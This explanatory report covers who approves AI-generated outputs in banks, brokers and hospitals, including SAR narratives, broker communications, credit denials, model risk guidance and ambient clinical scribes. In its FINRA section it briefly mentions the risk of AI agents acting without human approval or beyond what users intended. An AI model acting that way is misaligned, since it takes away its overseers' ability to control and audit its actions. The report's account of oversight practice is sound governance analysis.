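# Compliance officer and clinician sign-off on AI outputs in finance and healthcare

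## What does it mean to sign off an AI output?

Banks, brokers, hospitals and health insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents, raise alerts, score risks and recommend decisions. Many require a qualified employee to approve what the software produces. Sign-off means a named, qualified person's recorded approval of an AI output, before or after that output takes effect. The reviewer checks the output and may approve, change or reject it. The reviewer is usually a doctor or nurse in a clinic, and may be an investigator or compliance officer in a financial firm. Compliance officers advise the firm on the rules that bind it, and monitor and test whether it follows them.

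A reply to a patient is a simple example of sign-off. A 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote to her doctor through an online portal, worried about constant nausea. Software in the portal drafted a reply suggesting that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician discarded the draft and asked whether she could be pregnant. The case comes from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians at a rural health system.

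*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that account, describes how the drafting works. A language model drafts a reply from the patient's message and a summary of her medical record. The clinician deletes what is wrong or useless, adds what is missing, and sends the result. To estimate how much editing that takes, the team paid expert clinicians to write their own replies to 300 real messages, then compared those replies with drafts from three small models that a hospital can run on its own computers. With no tuning, about 7% of the drafts' content matched something in the expert's reply, and the drafts covered about 26% of what the expert had written. A mismatch is not always an error, since two good doctors will also answer differently, and larger models may do better. Still, the models were particularly poor at asking the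 patient for more information, which is what the reply to the woman with nausea needed to do.

At a bank, the process starts with an alert about a customer's account. If the bank suspects money laundering or another crime, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities, in the United States normally within 30 days of detecting the activity. The hardest part of the form is the narrative, a written account of who did what, when, where and how. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi et al., 2025) describes a system that sorts the alert data, classifies the suspected crime and drafts the narrative. A separate program compares the draft with the transaction records, and a human investigator then corrects and validates it. The finished form also gives the contact details of a compliance officer for the authorities to call.

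The investigator's review matters because AI models can invent facts. When the same team gave raw case data directly to two general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 (both now several generations old), the models made up interactions and transactions, even when explicitly told to add nothing. An investigator who misses such an error reports a customer to the authorities for something that never happened.

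### What the signature does

In both cases, one click records that someone checked the content, authorises sending the message to the patient or the report to the government, and names a person who is accountable for the result.

US regulators already separate these jobs in the Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic signatures. The eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". The rule covers records that drug and device makers keep for the agency, but not patient messages or SARs. Companies struggle with it even where it applies. One wrote to BioPharm International, a trade magazine, after an auditor noticed that up to ten reviewers were signing a single document. The company could give their names and titles but had never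 defined what each was supposed to have reviewed.

In practice, a signature can authorise a document without anyone having checked it. The best-known example is a scandal at US mortgage companies that broke in the summer of 2010. To foreclose on a home, the companies had to give courts sworn statements about the borrower's debt, and a small number of employees were signing very large numbers of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*. HUD OIG (2012), the inspector general of the US housing department, defined robosigning as signing automatically without verifying the facts. Those signatures authorised the filings and put a name on them, but nobody had done the checking that they attested to. AI played no part in this, but a drafting tool creates the same incentive by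 producing many documents for few signers.

Someone can also check an output without having authority over it or being accountable for it. A nurse may correct a draft that only the doctor can send. On a SAR, the investigator who validates the narrative and the compliance officer whose details appear on the form may be different people, so the officer may have to answer questions about a narrative that someone else checked.

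In California, a provider's review alone can change what a clinic must tell patients. *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), as reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws, requires a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health to tell them so and explain how to reach a human. This duty does not apply if a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed the disclaimer rule as existing law in August 2026. The statute defines eight terms, including "clinic" and "physician's office", but not reading or reviewing. A portal can easily log that a doctor pressed "send", but it is much harder to establish whether the doctor read the message, which determines whether the clinic must tell the patient that software wrote it.

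### Approving an output, approving a system

In the sign-offs described so far, the reviewer looks at one output at a time. An organisation can instead approve the system, decide that its outputs are good enough to go out unread, and inspect some of them later.

In 2019, an unnamed US bank asked the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, whether it could file certain suspicious activity reports (SARs) based on an automated alert, without an investigator reviewing the case. The proposal covered only structuring, in which a customer arranges cash transactions to avoid triggering the reports that banks must make. Software would fill in the form and generate the narrative from a fixed set of customer and transaction data.

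In the OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), the regulator agreed, on the strength of the conditions the bank had built in:

- Before filing, a case goes to a human investigator if the customer has set off any other kind of alert, has been the subject of an earlier SAR, or has sent or received wires involving certain high-risk countries around the same time.
- After filing, a new alert within 90 days or a request from law enforcement triggers a manual investigation.
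- Staff re-examine a sample of the filed reports by hand and file an amended report where they find a deficiency.

The OCC based its reasoning on how much judgement the task takes. Software can spot a run of cash deposits just under the reporting threshold from their size and frequency. Other grounds for suspicion, such as a transaction with no apparent lawful purpose, require someone to examine the facts and look for an innocent explanation. The OCC also refused the bank's request for a trial period free of enforcement action, and left questions about FinCEN's rules to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The letter is a narrow precedent because it concerned software that worked from preset scenarios and fixed data points. It offers little support to a bank that wants a language model to write and file narratives about complex fraud.

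The doctor's reply to the nauseous patient is an example of approval before use, in which an output takes effect only after a person accepts it. The structuring reports get review after use, in which a person examines all or some of the outputs once they have taken effect. Approval before use can stop a particular bad output, but someone has to read every one. Review after use takes less work and can reveal a pattern that no single case shows, such as a field that the software regularly leaves blank, but the first faulty outputs have already gone out by then. That matters less when the organisation can undo them, as when a bank amends a SAR, than when it can't, as when a patient has already followed a clinic's advice.

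Approving a system also draws on different knowledge from approving an output, so an organisation that has done one has not done the other. A committee that approves a drafting tool has seen test results and knows roughly how often the tool fails, but it has not read the message that a given patient will receive tomorrow. The doctor who signs off that message will have read it, but may not know how often the tool fails across the hospital.

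### The second signature before AI

Banks and hospitals asked for second signatures long before they had AI. Banks usually follow a "four-eyes" or "maker-checker" rule, under which one employee enters a payment and another approves it before the money moves. The rule makes fraud harder, because no one can act alone, and it can catch mistakes. In teaching hospitals, a trainee writes the note and a supervising physician countersigns it. Doctors have also long signed typed copies of notes they dictated. In all these arrangements a person did the original work, so a supervising physician can, for example, ask the trainee what the patient's abdomen felt like.

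Even so, the older practice sometimes fails badly. In August 2020 Citibank, acting as agent on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest but paid off the whole $894 million loan, as Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports. Three people had handled the payment under the bank's "six-eye" procedure. The law firm Cadwalader explains that the bank's software sent every payment out as an external wire unless staff overrode the default, which they had not done properly for the principal. According to the technology site BTW Media, all three employees believed that selecting one field would keep the principal inside the bank, when the instructions required three. The final on-screen warning didn't show the total or say that the principal was about to leave the bank. Citibank found the error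 the next day. Some lenders returned the money, and in September 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that the others had no right to keep it.

The extra checkers added little protection because their mistakes were not independent. Suppose each of three checkers misses one bad payment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given bad payment one time in a thousand. But if they share the same false belief about how the software works, three checkers catch no more than one would. A reviewer who forms a view of a case by reading the AI's draft has the same problem, because the reviewer's errors are then no longer independent of the software's.

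### What changes when software writes the draft

The volume of drafts rises because they take almost no effort to produce. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the 80% that never received a reply, and staff used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the real-world pilots, clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it, and the drafts were generally longer than what clinicians write themselves.

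The text also reads well whether or not it is right. Sarah Preum, a researcher on the Dartmouth study, says AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". A supervisor who gets a muddled, half-finished note from a tired trainee knows to slow down, but a language model describes an invented transaction in the same clean prose as the real ones.

The reviewer also has not done the underlying work. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer. It points to the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they produce it than when they read it, and suggests that doctors who let software write their notes may recall less about their patients. Similarly, bank investigators who assembled cases by hand from spreadsheets, customer files and messages had seen the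 evidence before they began writing, but those who start from a finished narrative have to go back to the records to check it, which takes time. When Naik and colleagues tried drafting directly with general-purpose models, validation and correction used up all the time saved by faster drafting.

These conditions favour automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. In the nausea case, a hurried doctor might have sent the dietary advice unchanged, and even a more careful doctor who corrected it might not have thought of pregnancy, because the draft didn't mention it. Such an omission is harder to catch than a wrong sentence. AHRQ notes that automation bias grows under time pressure and heavy workload, which are usually the reasons for buying the software. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Editing with AI*,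 a study of nine ophthalmologists answering questions about cataract surgery, that it can appear even when most drafts are good.

Two numbers describe how well a review works. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. The residual error rate is the share of outputs that are still faulty after review. If a fraction *e* of the drafts are faulty and the reviewer's detection rate is *d*, then

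residual error rate = *e* × (1 − *d*)

provided that the reviewer introduces no new errors. That proviso can fail. When the ophthalmologists told the model what to change instead of editing the text themselves, they spent less effort, but errors crept in.

A hypothetical clinic sends 1,000 AI-drafted messages a month. Of these drafts, 10% are faulty, and the clinic's doctors catch 70% of the faults. Thirty faulty messages reach patients each month, a residual error rate of 3%. The clinic then buys a better model, with faults in 5% of drafts, and uses it for 3,000 messages a month. The doctors read faster and trust the software more, so they catch only 50% of the faults. The residual error rate falls to 2.5%, but the number of faulty messages reaching patients rises to 75 a month.

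An organisation can rarely get either number from its own approval records, which show how many drafts the reviewers changed but not how many faulty ones they passed. To find that out, someone has to plant known errors among the drafts or have a second expert recheck work the first reviewer approved. A bank whose investigators corrected 70 narratives last month cannot tell from that figure whether 75 were faulty or 200.

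## Who approves AI outputs in financial institutions?

In most financial firms, the person who approves an AI output works in the business unit that uses it. A sales supervisor at a broker approves the marketing email, and a lending manager approves the loan. The compliance officer usually writes the policy that the supervisor applies, advises on hard cases, and later tests whether supervisors followed the policy. UK firms told the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that business leaders and executives are typically responsible for AI systems and their outputs, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

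Firms divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement they call the three lines model. The business unit takes the risk and runs the daily checks on it. The risk and compliance functions set limits, challenge the business's decisions and test its checks. Internal audit examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. For example, a bank might use a language model to draft replies to complaints. The head of complaints decides to adopt the tool, and a complaints handler approves each letter. Compliance reads a sample of the letters after they are sent. A year later, an auditor checks whether that sample was large enough to detect a month in which the letters were poor.

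The separation exists because a compliance officer who approved the letters could not then test them independently. Similarly, Regulatory Notice 22-10 (2022) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, treats the chief compliance officer's role as advisory unless the firm has also given that person supervisory duties. This distinction affects the officer's personal liability. Small firms often combine the two jobs.

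### Marketing and client messages at a US broker-dealer

Two FINRA rules determine who signs off on a message to a customer. Rule 3110 requires a firm to maintain a supervisory system with written procedures, and generally bars supervisors from supervising their own work. Rule 2210 covers communications with the public. Who must sign off depends largely on how many people will receive the message.

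Suppose a marketing employee asks a language model for an email about a bond fund, to go to 4,000 retail clients. Any written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication", and with some exceptions a registered principal must approve it before use. A registered principal is a licensed supervisor at a broker-dealer. The email then takes this route:

1. The employee checks the draft against the fund's documents and submits it for approval.
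2. The principal reads it against FINRA's content standards, which require a balanced account of risks and benefits and forbid exaggerated or promissory claims. If the model has written that the fund "delivers a steady 6%", the principal strikes the phrase or sends the email back.
3. The principal approves the final text, and the firm keeps it with the principal's name and the date of approval.
4. The firm files some kinds of material with FINRA as well, including much of the advertising for mutual funds.

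At many brokers, the approving principal works in the compliance department. That person acts as a supervisor when approving outputs, regardless of job title, so someone else should test the approvals.

A message to a single client is "correspondence", and nobody has to approve it in advance. The firm must review correspondence, but it can choose what to read according to risk, typically by searching for certain words and drawing a sample. A principal may delegate the reading but remains responsible for it. The record has to show who reviewed which message, when, and what the firm did about any serious problem. Under FINRA's supplementary material to Rule 3110, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review", a provision that has no equivalent in California's disclaimer law for clinics.

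AI drafting makes the two categories harder to keep separate. An adviser who used to write to ten clients in an afternoon can now send 200 messages, each with a different greeting and a sentence about the client's own portfolio. If they all contain the same sales pitch, the firm has probably sent a retail communication that no principal approved.

Prior approval is even harder to apply to chatbots, because the customer gets each reply before a principal can read it. FINRA still expects firms to supervise a chatbot's messages to investors under the same rules, according to the law firm Cahill's *AI Model Validation in Regulated Financial Firms*. A principal can approve the chatbot's design and test results, restrict the subjects it covers, and read transcripts later.

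FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, is the first to include a section on generative AI. It suggests that firms continually monitor prompts, responses and outputs. This can mean storing logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model was in use and when, and having people review outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias. The report also covers AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little or no step-by-step instruction. According to Cahill, the risks FINRA identifies include agents acting without human approval, agents going beyond what the user intended, and automated decisions that are hard to audit. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a person in an agent's workflow, how to track what the agent does, and how to restrict it.

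FINRA states in the report's introduction that the document creates no new legal or regulatory requirements. A broker therefore doesn't break a rule merely by declining to store its prompts, although record-keeping law may require it to keep some of them. However, a broker that sends the bond fund email without a principal's approval breaks an existing rule. FINRA also began a broad review of its rulebook in 2025, and the thresholds in Rule 2210 may change.

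Cahill proposes that firms treat an AI system as a participant in the supervisory chain, with a designated principal accountable for its output as for an employee's. This makes a named person responsible for the approval, but that person has less basis for judging the system's reliability than for judging an employee's. A supervisor learns over months which junior employees are careless with figures. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the vendor may replace it with a new version, so a run of good drafts is weaker evidence than it would be from an employee that the next one will be good.

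### From an alert to a suspicious activity report

The business unit usually approves AI outputs, but money-laundering reports are the main exception. US law requires a bank to appoint an anti-money-laundering compliance officer, often called the BSA officer after the Bank Secrecy Act. That officer or a committee usually decides whether to file a report, because the business unit earns money from the customer and so has a conflict of interest.

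A hypothetical case shows who does what. A home-care agency's income normally comes from two insurers. Over nine days, 14 people with no obvious connection to the agency each transfer $4,400 into its account, a total of $61,600. The agency sends most of the money to an account abroad.

1. **Alert.** Monitoring software scores the activity as unusual for this customer and opens an alert. Nobody has signed anything yet.
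2. **Triage.** An analyst compares the transfers with the customer's profile. The analyst can close the alert or escalate it, and here escalates it.
3. **Investigation.** An investigator collects account statements, identity documents, login records and earlier alerts. One item is a note from the branch. The owner had mentioned that staff were collecting money for a colleague's surgery overseas.
4. **Draft.** A language model writes the narrative from the case file. It gets the amounts right. It also writes that the customer "declined to explain" the transfers, and it leaves out the branch's note.
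5. **Check.** The investigator finds no record that anyone asked the customer for an explanation, and deletes the sentence. The investigator then considers the surgery story. Fourteen identical payments from people in nine states do not look like a staff collection, so the narrative now gives the explanation and the reasons for doubting it.
6. **Decision.** The investigator recommends filing. The BSA officer reads the narrative and the recommendation, and approves.
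7. **Filing.** The bank submits the report electronically to FinCEN, keeps a copy and the supporting documents for five years, and notifies its board. Other staff later recheck a sample of cases, and independent testers, often internal auditors, examine the whole process.

Under the banking regulators' examination manual, the 30-day deadline starts when the bank, after an appropriate review, knows or has reason to suspect that the activity is reportable, which is normally later than the alert. A bank that has not identified a suspect can take up to 60 days.

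Two people approve the narrative in steps 5 and 6, but only the investigator has seen the evidence. If the investigator had left in the sentence about the customer declining to explain, the BSA officer would have had no reason to doubt it, since it reads like something an investigator would know. The officer's review is good at catching a weak argument or a missing detail that the form requires, but poor at catching an invented fact unless the officer goes back to the case file.

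Nobody outside the bank is likely to catch it either, because the bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a report. The home-care agency therefore can't point out that no one ever asked.

Alerts that end at triage get the least scrutiny. One analyst's decision closes the case, and FinCEN said in October 2025 that the law does not require banks to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. If a bank uses software to close alerts and does not record why, it would struggle to tell later which ones it should have pursued. The OCC's 2019 letter on automated structuring reports does not address this problem, because it dealt with software that files reports, and a wrongly filed report leaves a document that someone can re-examine.

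### Refusing a loan

US law does not require anyone to approve a refusal of credit. An underwriter with authority to lend up to a set amount may decide whether to approve a mortgage or business loan. For credit cards, software often refuses all applicants below a cut-off score, sends borderline cases to an underwriter, and approves the rest.

The law does require an explanation. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must include the lender's name and address, but need not name an employee. It must also either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

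Somebody therefore has to decide how a score turns into reasons. The regulation's official commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the points that the applicant earned on each factor with the average points of a reference group, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses all applicants as the reference group. The other uses applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The choice can change the letter, as in this invented example with a pass mark of 100:

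| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 32 | 12 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 35 | 45 | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 30 | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| Total | 70 | 120 | | 101 | |

If the letter gives two reasons, they are a short credit history and a short time in the job under the first method, and high card balances and a short credit history under the second. Only an applicant who gets the second letter learns that paying down a card might help.

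The lender's model developers usually propose the method for choosing the reasons given in credit denial letters, compliance or legal staff approve it along with the standard wording, and software then writes the letters. Nobody signs off on each letter. If someone has attached the wrong sentence to a factor, every applicant who falls short on that factor gets the wrong reason until a complaint or an audit exposes the error.

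Adding an underwriter introduces a different error. Suppose an applicant passes the scoring stage, but an underwriter refuses the loan because the income documents look inconsistent. The commentary requires the letter to give the underwriter's reasons, since the applicant failed at that stage. A system that automatically lists the applicant's weakest factors from the model will send a false explanation, even though neither the model nor the underwriter made a mistake. To avoid this, the underwriter has to record a reason as well as a decision, and someone has to make sure the letter gives that reason.

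### Approving the model itself

A bank has to decide that a model is fit to use before it produces any of these outputs. From 2011 to April 2026, US banks based their approach on SR 11-7, model risk guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation then replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued the same text to national banks as *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

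The guidance does not name an official who must approve a model, but it asks banks to make clear who is responsible for each stage. In a typical large bank, the business unit that wants the model states its purpose, and developers build and test it. Validators examine its design and data, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. A model risk committee, or a senior risk executive for less important models, then approves it, often with conditions such as a limit on loan size. The business unit monitors the model in use. Internal audit evaluates whether the process is rigorous and whether staff follow it, without repeating the validation.

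Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the Federal Reserve text advises banks to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to restrict or closely monitor the model until it is validated.

The central idea in both versions is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get things changed. Under SR 26-2, these reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. A validator who finds a serious fault but can't delay the launch doesn't provide effective challenge under this definition. Neither does an investigator who corrects the same invented sentence every week but can't get the drafting tool fixed.

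The new guidance is weaker than many descriptions of model governance assume. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast, so a bank must work out suitable controls for them from its general risk management.

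The guidance covers only some of the software used to prepare suspicious activity reports. It applies to statistical models that score transactions, but excludes deterministic rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them, which probably rules out software that simply flags repeated cash deposits just below a threshold. It also excludes the language model that writes the narrative, so it sets out no validation process for the component that can invent facts about a customer. The agencies also withdrew SR 21-8, their 2021 statement on applying model risk principles to anti-money-laundering systems. In July 2026 they were still planning to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

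Extending the guidance to language models would not be simple. Validators conventionally test a model on inputs with known answers. Cahill points out that a language model can give different outputs for the same input, and that many of its tasks have no single correct answer. A bank can measure how often a credit model misjudges who will default, but to estimate a drafting tool's error rate, someone must first decide what counts as a faulty narrative and then review enough narratives.

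### How the FCA judges oversight

The FCA, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, has chosen not to write AI-specific rules about who approves what. Instead, in October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), which contains 20 brief case studies and creates no new requirements, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains. The FCA's paper applies both to tools that staff use to support their own decisions and to tools that customers see.

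The best governance case in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) is a firm that set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before deployment. Other firms added governance only after they had deployed a tool, or failed to adapt their monitoring when the system changed. According to an alert in the National Law Review, when risks emerged at firms that had deployed first, staff had no clear way to raise a problem or challenge a decision, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left them with too few records for an audit. Some had accepted vendors' assurances without testing them.

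One firm used AI to reword its responses to complaints. Before deployment, it showed the new wording to a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Internal reviewers such as complaints handlers can check a letter's accuracy, but they are badly placed to judge whether customers will understand it.

The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise, and warns that adding a reviewer does not automatically reduce risk. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), firms can rely too heavily on manual review, which gives them false comfort while the underlying problem with the model or its governance remains. Suppose a lender's software misreads the income of self-employed applicants, and the lender responds by having a person approve every refusal. If the screen shows only the software's income figure, that person will approve the same mistake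 each time. Managers may also feel less urgency about fixing the software.

Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) interprets the guidance to mean that firms should also be able to name two people for each use of AI, one with day-to-day oversight and one with ultimate accountability for deploying it. The second will often be a senior manager, someone whom UK regulation makes personally accountable for an area of the business. The FCA expects senior managers to understand the risks well enough to oversee them, but not to be technical specialists.

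As evidence, the cases have limits. The FCA chose them to illustrate its points, and "some firms" could mean three or thirty.

### How much runs without a person?

The Bank of England and the FCA reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) that 86% of the 196 firms that responded were using AI, up from 75% in the Bank of England's 2024 report of the same name. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that some of that rise may come from differences in the respondents and questions.

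In a 2024 survey, 2% of financial firms' AI uses made decisions without a person. According to a summary on Mondaq, more than half involved some automated decision-making, and about 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the firm had designed them to bring in a person for critical or ambiguous decisions.

The 2026 survey also produced a figure of 2%, but it measures something else. It is the share of firms that have deployed AI agents with broad autonomy, among the 105 that answered the detailed questions. That is about two firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the rest of the breakdown, in which a firm could appear more than once:

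| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Given the 46% in the second row, many AI outputs probably take effect without a person approving each one. An agent that works within predefined rules may carry out thousands of actions that nobody approves individually, because someone approved the rules beforehand. We also can't tell from the number of firms how many decisions are involved. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems that firms reported, so two firms could be responsible for a great many automated decisions or very few.

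Firms are more cautious about using AI agents where a mistake would be expensive. Sixteen per cent use agents for automated customer communications, and 34% do so or plan to within a year. No more than 9% use or plan to use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

The survey also shows that firms concentrate their checks before deployment. Lewis Silkin reports that human approval and review before deployment were widespread and that 94% of firms had a firm-wide AI policy, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic review. Approvals therefore depend heavily on what a firm knew about a system at launch. Firms may have known little about systems from outside suppliers, since only 24% relied on deep technical understanding for those systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves.

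Some regulators now doubt that a person should approve each output. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important. Hong Kong's securities regulator reached a similar position after surveying 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026, 30% of which already used AI agents. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, the regulator wants firms to match their controls to a system's permissions and potential harm, and does not require a person to approve every output or action. Firms must still define what data a system can access and what it may do, and ensure that people can monitor it and intervene.

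## Who approves AI outputs in hospitals and clinics?

Health care still depends on a person approving every AI output, though some financial regulators now doubt that this should be required. The approver is usually the clinician who would have done the work without the software. The doctor who saw the patient signs the note, a radiologist signs the report on a scan, and a pharmacist clears a drug order that triggered a warning. A hospital's compliance department deals mainly with billing, privacy and fraud, and rarely reads clinical text before it takes effect.

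### Who signs what

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician who held the consultation checks and signs the draft. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes clinicians professionally responsible for any information that a scribe collects on their behalf. Castro (2026), a physician, argues in *AI in clinical documentation* that clicking "sign" is not authorship, and wants hospitals to label AI-generated text and define how closely a clinician must engage with it to count as its author.

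In many clinics, patient messages go to a shared inbox, where a nurse or medical assistant answers the routine ones and passes the rest to a doctor. Who approves an AI-drafted reply therefore depends on what the patient asked.

Radiologists and pathologists sign the reports on scans and tissue samples. Much of the AI they use does a narrow job, such as marking a possible nodule, and the specialist writes the report. Newer tools also draft the report. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave "breakthrough" status to at least two products that draft chest X-ray findings for a radiologist to review, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That status is meant to help with development and FDA review but does not allow a company to sell the product. A radiologist checking such a draft has an advantage over a doctor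 checking a note because the X-ray is still available. The radiologist can look at it before reading the draft, and a colleague can repeat the reading a year later.

Nurses and pharmacists more often respond to alerts than approve documents. Suppose a doctor orders the heart drug digoxin for a patient with low potassium, which makes the drug more toxic, and software flags the low result. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, often by picking a reason from a menu. A hospital pharmacist then reviews the order and can hold it and phone the doctor, but usually can't substitute another drug without the doctor's agreement or a standing hospital policy. The nurse about to give the dose has the last chance to question it. When an alert warns that a patient is deteriorating, a nurse is often the first to respond, and examines the patient and decides whether to call a doctor. Dismissing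 an alert may take one click and can leave little for anyone to recheck, as when a bank analyst closes an alert at triage.

### From a consultation to a signed note

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI documentation tools and described the usual steps from speech to record. An invented consultation shows where information can go missing. A 61-year-old woman who takes over-the-counter aspirin every day sees her doctor about a painful knee. While climbing onto the couch, she mentions that she "went blank for a second" at the wheel last month, so her sister drove her in.

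1. A microphone records the room. When the doctor presses the inside of the knee the patient winces, but neither of them mentions it, so the finding never reaches the software.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript and labels the speakers. The doctor had asked whether she still took aspirin every day, and she had answered "mm-hm". The software drops her answer.
3. A language model drafts the note from the transcript, sometimes using the patient's existing record as well. It has to select what is clinically relevant. The draft leaves out the aspirin, because the question seems to have had no answer, and the remark about driving, which came between two comments about the traffic.
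4. The doctor reads the draft. Every sentence in it is true. Nothing on the screen points to the wince, the aspirin or the blank moment at the wheel, so the doctor has to remember them.
5. The doctor signs, and the note goes into the record, often by copy and paste. Some products then delete the recording and the transcript.

The second step is a known weakness. O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition frequently mistranscribes or omits brief replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", and that accuracy falls in noisy rooms and when several people talk. In one test, a system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. A doctor has a fair chance of noticing that error, but not the omission of a brief reply.

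The omission can also make a later check fail. Suppose another doctor prescribes naproxen a month after this visit. Naproxen is a painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding in someone who takes aspirin. The interaction software compares the new drug with the patient's medication list, but aspirin isn't on the list, so the pharmacist sees no warning.

Doctors and nurses left things out of the record before AI scribes existed. One nursing study in the review found that about half of the patient problems staff discussed aloud were never recorded, and where researchers compared AI with clinicians directly, the AI omitted less but invented more. But a doctor who types the note can at least consider the driving remark before leaving it out, whereas with a scribe the language model makes that choice and the doctor may never realise that anything was omitted.

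Deleting the recording makes this harder to correct, because an auditor can then judge whether the note is clear and well organised but not whether it is complete. However, recordings of medical consultations are sensitive, and O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate.

### Approving the system

In large US health systems, a committee of clinicians, data specialists, lawyers and security staff often decides whether doctors can use an AI scribe. The committee reviews the vendor's test results, may run a pilot in a few departments, and approves the tool with conditions, such as which specialties may use it. Hospitals generally set up these committees under their own policies, so the committees' powers vary, and a small hospital may leave the decision to whoever buys its software. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, recommended formal AI governance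 in September 2025, but its guidance is voluntary.

A committee's approval can go out of date when a vendor changes the model. In 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy calling for regular audits of AI-driven clinical review tools, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. The tools would get a full review each year, and a significant change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines could also trigger an audit. The policy commits the association to lobbying for these checks but does not bind hospitals.

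In England, a named clinician, called the clinical safety officer, oversees work on the clinical risks of health software and approves the safety case. This role is part of two mandatory NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy the software. SSLMCs, which advises general practices, says the officer overseeing an AI scribe must be registered with a professional body and trained in DCB0160.

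NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the job. The officer may run workshops to identify hazards, and checks the evidence that the organisation has reduced each risk or has good reason to accept it. The hazard log lists the risks and what the organisation has done about them. The clinical safety case report argues from that evidence that the software is safe enough to use. For scribes, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* names missing critical information as a possible hazard. A practice's log entry for the aspirin problem might read:

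| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note leaves out a medicine that the patient mentioned |
| Possible harm | A later prescriber orders a drug that interacts with it |
| Control | The clinician reads every draft before signing |
| Remaining risk | The officer's judgement of how likely and how severe the harm is |

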